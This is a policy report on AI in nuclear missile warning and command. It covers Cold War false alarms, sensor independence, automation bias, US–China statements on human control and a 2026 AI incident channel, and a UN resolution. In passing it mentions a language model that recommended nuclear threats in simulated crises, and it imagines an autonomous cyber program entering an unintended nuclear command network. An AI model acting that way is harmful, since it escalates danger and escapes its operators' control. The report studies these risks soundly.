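On 9 November 1979, a false warning of a massive Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the test data entered the live warning computers by mistake.

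Newspapers blamed an employee who had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the simulation had reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning warning of 250 missiles, then another warning of 2,200. In this account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he was told in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates was retelling someone else's story, so these details are less certain than the military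 record.

Neither the satellites nor the radars showed any sign of an attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains, which revealed that the alarm was false. The pattern of the simulated attack would not have revealed this, because it was meant to look real. NORAD later spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that it would no longer test software on the live system.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

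*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, reconstructs the next serious alarm. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, and then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too.

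The false alarm came from test messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the connections worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's officers could not see the error because they had no display of their own outgoing messages. The false alarm happened again on 6 June, while engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The engineers blamed the chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that they had been unable to make it fail again in tests.

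Officers dismissed the alarm within minutes. Warning satellites and the coastal radars that watch for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts, and those feeds showed no missiles. The numbers in the alarm also followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. But data from the remaining radars, including those that would confirm an attack by intercontinental missiles, reached the other posts only through NORAD.

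Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. They were less sure that the crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed bad data. One sign of confusion was that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that the outcome could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

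NORAD changed the format of the line test, added software to check outgoing messages and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, they now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first.

### Sunlight and five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow where officers had to judge such reports.

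Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) infer in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. It was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, close to the edge of the Earth. The designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the Sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana could line up. Clouds high enough to have little air above them could then have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. Forden and colleagues present this explanation as a guess, but it fits the geometry and the Soviet response. The year after the alarm, the Soviet Union began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup. Sunlight could not reflect towards both satellites' infrared sensors from the same place at the same time.

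Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. He drew on his beliefs about American strategy, which were not in the sensor data. Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that he also checked for visual confirmation of a launch, found that the alarm was false and told his superiors.

Podvig's description of Soviet procedure suggests that Petrov's false alarm was less likely to lead to nuclear war than people assume when they credit him with preventing one. After an alarm, Soviet leaders could send a preliminary command that made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving the order. The alarm was still dangerous, because a preliminary command would have removed an important safeguard at a very tense time.

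### What a second sensor adds

An illustrative example shows why independent confirmation is so valuable. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. If it sounds an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 1%

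In 100 million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

A second sensor with the same error rates that fails for unrelated reasons would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only one of the 10,000 false ones. When both sensors sound an alarm, the chance of a real attack is therefore 98 in 99, or about 99%. But if a single fault sets off both sensors, the second alarm adds no information, and the chance stays near 1%.

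Real sensors would probably fall in between, with a few faults in common. The table shows how the chance of a real attack depends on the fraction of one sensor's false alarms caused by a fault that also sets off the other.

| False alarms with a common fault | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

Even if a fault shared by both warning systems causes only 1% of false alarms, an alarm from both is no more informative than a coin toss. Testers could easily miss a fault this rare.

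If one sensor reports an attack but an independent sensor that should also detect it does not, the chance of a real attack falls to about one in 10,000. American officers faced a similar situation in 1979 and 1980.

The result also depends on the estimated chance of an attack before the alarm, which nobody knows. In a severe crisis, officers might put that chance at one in 1,000. A single alarm would then make them about 91% sure of an attack, even if the sensor was no more reliable than before. This supports Sagan's point about political tension.

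A second sensor protects against false detections, but not against misjudging a real missile. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles during a submarine exercise, and the projected path of one seemed to threaten the United States. Additional working sensors would also have detected that missile, because it was real.

### How sensors come to share a fault

Infrared satellites and radars detect missiles in different physical ways, but their data may pass through the same fusion program, which combines data from several sensors into one picture. Suppose this program gives officers a single confidence score, and an error makes it count an old radar track as confirmation of a new satellite alert. The sensors would still be independent, but the score would be too high because it would treat the alert as confirmed by radar when it wasn't.

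The chip that failed in June 1980 caused a fault of this kind. The sensors worked, but the equipment that packaged their results introduced an error. Officers could catch it because the direct feeds bypassed that equipment. If a military replaced its direct feeds with a single fused picture, the same fault would be much harder to notice. A fusion program can help officers notice that two sensors disagree, but only if its designers make it show the disagreement instead of averaging it away.

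Training data could also give different warning programs the same faults. Machine-learning programs learn from examples, and no country has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to rely on missile tests and simulations. An infrared program and a radar program would process different signals, but both might learn from the same simulated attack. If the simulation was wrong about how enemy missiles behave, both programs could mistake the same space launch for an attack or miss a real one. Buying the programs from different companies would not help if the companies used the same simulation.

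An intruder could deliberately create a shared fault. The false numbers of June 1980 were random, which helped to expose them. Someone who had broken into a shared network could send every command post false data showing the same plausible attack, much as the simulation did by accident in 1979. The intruder could also erase signs of a real attack. Shanahan warns that an adversary could also fake audio or video of a leader making threats. This would not affect the sensors, but it might make officers think an attack was likely before any alarm sounded, which would make a false alarm more convincing.

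### What is in use and what is planned

The United States has automated parts of its warning system since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes early computers that tracked bombers, radars that filtered out clutter, and satellites that by the 1970s could recognise the infrared signature of a missile. Whether the country already uses AI for nuclear warning depends partly on whether such systems count as AI.

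The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop where 30 officials and specialists broadly agreed that AI was already part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), mainly in early warning and signal processing. In the United States this meant what the report calls classic AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. The disagreement is probably about the meaning of "AI", since Shanahan is mostly concerned with newer systems that learn from data.

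*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how the rule-based programs identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. It also discusses Pathfinder, a NORAD program that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The paper's source for Pathfinder is a 2021 news report, so the program's current role in nuclear warning is uncertain.

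The more ambitious American uses are still experiments or plans. According to Hays, the military is exploring AI that could distinguish missiles from space debris and solar reflections, and the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms to identify missile trajectories amid clutter. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also asked for data scientists and spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the work had yet to begin. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. The workshop participants said that much of the network was too old to run AI, and that they knew of no US guidance for judging proposals.

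Public evidence about Russia is much weaker. Podvig writes that the Soviet warning system sorted alarms into levels such as "a single target" and "a massive launch", and may have sent the most serious ones to the General Staff automatically. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a backup system that could send launch orders by rocket if an attack had destroyed the normal links. Soviet planners in the 1980s discussed letting it issue the order without a person, but the leadership did not support the idea and the system never operated that way. These systems predate modern AI and are poor evidence of what Russia uses now. Automated warning would matter more today than in 1983, because since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a missile launch. Podvig thinks the provision may be partly intended to keep attackers uncertain.

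China's 2017 national AI plan calls for AI to become "quickly embedded" in defence innovation, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023). This general ambition does not show that AI helps to run China's warning system. If Chinese alerts really reach a command centre within three or four minutes, much of the processing is probably automatic, but ordinary software could do that. McDonnell and colleagues, writing for the US State Department, considered it likely that the United States, Russia and China would all explore nuclear uses of AI, but this forecast is not evidence that any of them has deployed it.

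### Trusting the machine

People who have to check a machine's output may trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. The workshop participants noted that considerable research had found that people assume machine outputs are more reliable than human ones. People may even follow a machine's instructions when there are obvious reasons not to. The participants also agreed that more psychological research is needed into how people react to the way information is presented, with or without AI. The general tendency is therefore better established than its strength in a missile-warning centre.

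Hays compares the danger of automated haste to the case of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's advanced combat computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The case is better evidence of the effects of stress and haste than of excessive trust in a machine.

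Officers doubted their computers during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and they had good reasons to. The satellites Petrov was monitoring in 1983 had entered service that year. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that faulty equipment sent false information two or three times a year. American officers also had a lot of practice. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every four days.

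An AI filter that worked well would take away much of the officers' practice in rejecting false alarms. In a hypothetical case, officers receive 100 false alarms a year and reject 99, so one gets through. A new filter cuts the false alarms to ten, but the officers now trust the system more and reject only eight. Two get through, so the officers and software together perform worse than before, even though the software produces far fewer false alarms. McDonnell and colleagues list loss of skill among the risks of AI in nuclear operations. Regular drills with false alarms might help, although the 1979 accident shows why they should not run on the live system.

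Procedures can also lead people to trust warnings too much, as SAC's standing order to alert the bombers did before June 1980. Comparing the direct feeds before alerting the bombers was an inexpensive remedy, and a similar rule could apply to an AI program's output.

### Fewer errors or faster decisions

The case for AI in warning is still substantial. If a better classifier cut the false-alarm rate in the example from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 1% to about 9%. Officers would also have fewer false alarms to investigate. A program that took the Sun's position into account might have prevented the 1983 alarm, although that would not have required AI. The Soviet Union and Russia later changed hardware and software to filter out reflected sunlight.

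A stricter filter reduces false alarms but can discard a real attack. Hart and Goldwater described this balance as a continuing problem, because the system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators. A program that learns to distinguish missiles from reflections more accurately could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, while one that only raises the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

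Supporters also hope that AI would give leaders more time. On Blair's timeline, crews take about three minutes to assess a satellite alert, and the president has about seven to decide. If software cut the assessment to one minute, the president might have nine. McDonnell and colleagues list such extra time among the ways AI could reduce nuclear risk. But the two extra minutes would come before radar confirmation, because software cannot make the radars detect a missile before it flies into their view.

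Some workshop participants feared that AI would shorten the time for a decision, because fast analysis encourages fast decisions and speeds up the conflict. Commanders might also use the minutes AI saves to prepare more options. Hays argues that modernisation should put resilience and backups ahead of speed, because faster processing could lead officers to act before another sensor has confirmed an alarm.

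The workshop report recommends that a government compare AI with other ways of gaining time before adopting it. The Soviet Union dealt with unreliable warning mainly by planning to retaliate after an attack had landed. This gains much more than two minutes, but a country that does this must accept the loss of many land-based missiles and ensure that enough weapons and communications survive.

The benefits are clearest for a program that reduces the false alarms of one sensor and leaves the other sensors separate. A program that combines all the sensors' data into one answer is more convenient for officers but creates the most opportunities for a shared fault. The workshop presenters were least worried about AI when people could check its output without time pressure, but missile warning allows almost no time for such checks.

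### Human control before the launch decision

A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983, because people already controlled that decision and the errors arose before it. By the time an AI-assisted warning reaches a president, software may have filtered the signals, classified the object, combined the sensor data, scored the threat and ranked the possible responses. If a fault in one program makes two sensors appear to confirm an attack and the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the rule requires, but based on a machine's mistake. Any promise limited to the launch decision, including the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024, allows this.

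Some American wording goes further. Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. "Informing" could cover missile warning, but "in the loop" does not specify what the human has to do. It describes both an officer with 30 seconds to approve a confidence score and one with separate sensor feeds and the authority to reject the score. The workshop participants found the same problem with the political statements that four of the five main nuclear powers have made about human control.

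The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 also has a policy statement on AI and nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from commanders and the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision. It does not mention missile warning. A lawyer might argue that "weapons systems" includes it, because the US Air Force classes NC3 as a weapons system, but the other two items concern steps after the president's decision.

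The information behind a decision may also come from outside the nuclear network, and Shanahan considers this the harder problem. One source is Project Maven, an American military programme that uses AI to analyse images. An intelligence analyst might also draft a report with a language model of the kind that recommended nuclear threats in simulated crises. Shanahan wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would not make the assessments correct, but a president who knew AI had been used could ask for a version prepared without it.

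A rule for the earlier stages could require that no single failure can make two warning sensors appear to confirm the same attack. Like the 1989 agreement's definition of interference, it would specify an effect, so it would cover a faulty chip as well as a neural network. A government could comply by sending each sensor's data to command posts by a separate route, using different software and training data for each sensor, and having officers compare the results. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater recommended a related separation between the people who decide whether an attack is under way and those who respond to it.

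Other countries could not easily check whether a government was following such a rule, but a government could adopt it without waiting for a treaty, because accurate warning is in its own interest. For the United States and Russia, adopting it would also be one way to carry out Article 1 of the 1971 accidents agreement, which requires safeguards against the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

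## US–China statements on human control and the 2026 AI incident channel

In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so their promise does not cover missile warning. In 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these commitments is binding, and the two governments' accounts of them sometimes differ.

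### The sentence of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The American account of the meeting recorded "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, said on ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that the Chinese account had the same sentence. He "wouldn't call it an agreement", but thinks the statement showed that the two countries had the same intent. American officials had worked for about two years to get it.

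The 2024 sentence mentions only a single decision, not what leads up to it. That makes it narrower than the promise in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which has the same wording as General Cotton's and covers "informing" a president's decision as well as executing it. Chris McGuire, another former official on the podcast, is comfortable with the narrower scope. McGuire wants AI throughout NC3, including early warning, as long as a person makes the first decision to use nuclear weapons, and expects machines to make many decisions after that, perhaps including some about further nuclear use.

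In a harder case that Vaddi describes, a president approves a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike their targets without further human approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way, but Vaddi can imagine policymakers wanting one in 30 years. A person would have made "the decision", so both governments could say they had kept their word.

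The promise was easy to make. When McGuire suggested an American version inside the White House in 2021, Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. Checking the promise would be much harder, because each country would have to learn how the other is putting AI into its armed forces, which Vaddi calls a well-kept secret.

### What the two governments announced in September 2026

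After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments spoke of "strategic stability". Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that the two governments meant different things by the term.

AI came up again in September, during trade talks. Lonergan describes a meeting in New York where American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

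Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of outcomes, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list does not use it.

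The difference in names is probably harmless. The bigger problem is that neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Both a false alarm from an AI warning program and a criminal's use of a chatbot to rob a bank could qualify. Lonergan adds that China sees AI partly as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, so Beijing might want to report things that Washington would consider free speech. If the two sides fill the channel with complaints, an urgent message about a command network will be easier to miss.

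The Chinese list also reports that the two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments promised to speed up this work, at a summit that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs. The memorandum could be more useful for nuclear command than the AI channel, because it would connect the armed forces directly, whereas neither government has said who will staff the AI channel.

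### Shenzhen and Bessent's oral report

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The table compares what each government said about human control after the three meetings where it came up.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Written: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written: the same sentence |
| Washington, September 2026 | The written passage on the AI dialogue and channel does not mention it | Written: AI "must be kept under human control" |
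| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Oral: no major military operation without a human involved | Written: Xi said AI should always remain under human control |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that Xi called for human control. It does not indicate what Trump replied, and it does not mention military decisions.

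The claim about military operations comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first wording is broader. It would cover a drone choosing which way to turn, while the second might not cover a cyber operation against a single computer. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon is involved in whatever it does next but may not control it.

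Bessent's report is plausible because it is consistent with Xi's general position, and China's disarmament ambassador had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should stay under human control. But China has not put the military version in writing, so it could later deny having agreed to it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

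The leaders also may not have agreed on what superintelligence means. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed it without defining it. BigGo is a news aggregator, so this is weak evidence, but no published definition contradicts it.

Trump has not repeated the 2024 sentence in any of these accounts. Bessent's version comes closest, because a nuclear launch is a major military operation.

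### Whether the dialogue has met

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the two governments had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. The channel was apparently not working when Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the speech on 11 November.

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks describe that as a session of the dialogue. Both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the two governments counted their talks before the summit as the first. If so, the dialogue has met at least once, though under another name and alongside talks on tariffs. There is no public sign yet that anyone has tested the channel or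 sent a message through it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Lonergan's case for modest expectations

Lonergan proposes judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement. Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the 1971 accidents agreement's duty to report interference, offer some guidance, although the rivalry and the technology are different now.

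This is a lower standard, but the two countries might meet it. Both expect large military benefits from AI. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Unlike a ceiling on military AI, a communication channel would not conflict with those ambitions. Neither government would have to let inspectors into its command network, so the channel also avoids the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Each side can also easily tell whether the other is using the channel, because a caller knows whether anyone answered.

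Lonergan's description fits the channel better than it fits the 2024 sentence. The sentence is closer to a limit on how states make nuclear decisions than to a means of communication, and nobody outside the two governments can see whether they respect it. As a confidence-building measure, it reveals only a little about each side's intentions.

When expectations are low, a government can present a phone line as a major achievement, and it may then feel less pressure to negotiate stricter rules. But no stricter rules on AI in nuclear command were close to agreement before the channel was set up, so it has probably not displaced any yet.

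### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed stricter rules shortly before the September summit, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), another Reuters report, describes the proposals and notes that neither government has publicly endorsed them.

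Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

Sisson's rule is much weaker than a no-attack pledge, because a general could still order an attack on the other side's command network. The United States may therefore find it easier to accept than the ban on intrusion that American experts opposed in the Carnegie–Shanghai study. The rule would also address the danger of software starting a nuclear crisis without permission, which no leader would gain from.

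The word "start" is hard to apply when an AI agent chooses its own targets. Suppose an officer orders an agent to gain access to "enemy military communications" and the agent picks a nuclear command network from among hundreds of possible targets. The officer started the operation but did not choose that network. The rule would need to require human approval for each entry into a protected network, and the agent would need some way to recognise one. That is difficult when nuclear and conventional forces use the same links and neither side will tell the other which networks to avoid. The proposal also concerns attacks, so it might not cover an agent that only copied messages.

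Jiang's second proposal is a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, the two countries could use identical language while allowing their machines very different amounts of autonomy, as the 2024 sentence already permits. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called that sentence an important point of convergence, but noted that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. In its summary, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

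Experience suggests that agreeing on a definition of human control will take time. The Brookings–Tsinghua group saw a need for common vocabulary and produced two parallel glossaries, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has gained only ten terms since its first publication. The experts had no official power to commit anyone, yet they still found it easier to write two lists than one. Parallel definitions of human control would still be useful because they would show where the two countries disagree. For example, one might require an officer to examine the raw sensor data before approving a warning, while the other might require only a signature.

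Jiang also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. One side's automated defences might respond to a suspicious program, and the other side's software might treat that response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that its AI had acted by accident or without authorisation, or that it was still investigating.

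### A cyber tool in the wrong network

Suppose that, during a week of tension over Taiwan, an American unit sends an autonomous program into a Chinese military supply network to map it. The network shares equipment with another network that carries orders to missile brigades. The program follows a connection its operators did not know about, and Chinese technicians find the program on the computers that relay launch orders.

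None of the existing statements clearly forbids this. Nobody has decided to use nuclear weapons, so the 2024 sentence does not apply. Mapping a supply network is hardly a "major military operation", and in any case a human launched the program.

Washington could truthfully say that the entry was an accident, but a government preparing a first strike would say the same. The message would also confirm that the program was American and that the United States had been spying on the supply network. Saying that the program had acted without authorisation would be no more comforting, because it would suggest that American commanders could not control their own software and might be unable to stop it. The safest early message would be that an investigation was under way, but if Chinese officers feared an attack within the hour, they might see that as stalling.

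China could use the channel first, by telling Washington what it had found and demanding that the program stop. Doing so would reveal how well China can detect intruders, and American officials might suspect that China was trying to trick them into identifying their own tools. If they had not noticed the program's detour, they might honestly deny everything, and Chinese technicians with the evidence in front of them would think they were lying.

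Some invented numbers show how little a bare message can achieve. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They expect an innocent government to send a message claiming an accident 90% of the time, and a guilty one to send it 80% of the time. After the message arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%

The message has hardly changed anything, because both kinds of government would send it. Now suppose that Washington also sends the command that shuts the program down and a list of every computer it reached. A government that wanted to keep its access would rarely do that. If a guilty government would do so 10% of the time and an innocent one 60% of the time, the chance of a deliberate intrusion falls to

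0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 14%

The information is convincing because a government loses something useful by sharing it. American operators might use the same methods against other targets, and China would learn how to block them, so even an innocent government might refuse. A guilty one could also give up one program and keep a second, as with the notify-and-withdraw pledge, so the 10% might be too low.

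If both countries had adopted Sisson's rule, the accident would break it even though a deliberate attack ordered by a general would not. Washington would therefore have to admit to a violation in order to reassure China. That might make the message slightly more believable, since governments seldom falsely admit to breaking a rule. But it would also give officials a reason to stay silent, so it would help if the two countries agreed in advance that a prompt report of an accident would not count as bad faith.

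### The unanswered calls of 2023

All of this depends on someone answering. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon that American officials considered a spy craft crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. In an article quoted by Reuters, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University cites the episode as a reason to doubt the existing military hotline. Freeman thinks the cause is the Chinese hierarchy, in which junior officers cannot take the initiative and no one wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

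The objection is serious because the balloon incident resembled those the AI channel is supposed to handle. One country's craft was somewhere it should not have been, and the other wanted to know why. If the hierarchy needs days to agree on an answer, a new phone line will not help during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile.

But China lost little by staying silent in 2023, because the balloon was slow and no one expected it to start a nuclear war. If Chinese leaders thought the United States might be about to mistake an accident for an attack, they would have a much stronger reason to pick up the phone. They might still respond too slowly, and one incident is not enough evidence to tell whether they would.

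The objection also applies more to conversations than to notices. In the Taiwan example, Washington could send its message and the shutdown command even if no Chinese officer was allowed to reply. But if the program were Chinese and the network American, Washington would be waiting for a message that Chinese officers could not send without their superiors' approval.

Silence would then be hard to interpret. With the numbers from the example, a guilty government sends no message 20% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, so silence raises the chance of a deliberate intrusion from 50% to 67%. But if American officials know that China almost never responds within the first hour, whether it is guilty or not, they should learn almost nothing from its silence. An official who does not know this, or forgets it under pressure, could mistake bureaucratic delay for a sign of guilt.

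The two governments could reduce the delay by agreeing on a few standard messages that duty officers could send without approval. A message such as "We have received your report and are checking" would commit neither country to anything. US–Russian launch notices have survived much worse relations, probably in part because they are routine. Regular tests of the channel before anyone needed it would also show whether it was staffed at both ends.

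Staffing could be a problem for the United States as well. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, according to Reuters, while the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility on the American side. The Treasury has led the talks with China so far. An urgent question about malware in a missile network would have to reach the military officers who could answer it, and passing it through several departments would delay an answer that both presidents need quickly.

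### Russia's absence

Russia is not part of the 2024 statement, the dialogue or the channel, and it is the only one of the five main nuclear powers without a comparable public statement on human control. Like any UN member, Russia can support a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, but the resolution is not binding.

This is a large omission, given the size of Russia's arsenal and its history of automation, including Perimeter, the Soviet backup launch system. McGuire also mentions Poseidon, an unmanned Russian weapon that American officials worry could lead to accidental use. A promise about human control might require Moscow to explain how both systems work, which it may not want to do.

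The United States and China could ask Russia to adopt the 2024 sentence on human control during the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen. China accepted that sentence without giving up weapons or admitting inspectors. Extending the incident channel to Russia would take more work, but Russia and the United States could build on their 2013 arrangement for cyber inquiries. The missing link would be between Russia and China, whose existing hotline has no publicly known procedure for AI.

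## General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command

The US and Chinese statements on human control cover only those two countries. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command that is meant for all nuclear-armed states. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), it was the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject. The Assembly demanded human control over the entire nuclear command network, which is more than Presidents Biden and Xi had promised. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution.

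### What the Assembly demanded, urged and stressed

Mexico began consulting other governments on the text in July 2025 and introduced it that October in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is two pages long, with a preamble on the Assembly's concerns and four numbered paragraphs on what it wants done.

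In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that the demand also covers systems without AI, so the paragraph does not need to define AI. It would apply to Perimeter, the Soviet backup system for sending launch orders, even if Perimeter had no modern software.

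Whether the resolution's demand covers warning satellites depends on what counts as a command system, and countries use the term differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that in China it refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems. The American definition also includes planning and situational awareness. A Chinese official could therefore read the demand as excluding warning satellites more easily than an American official could.

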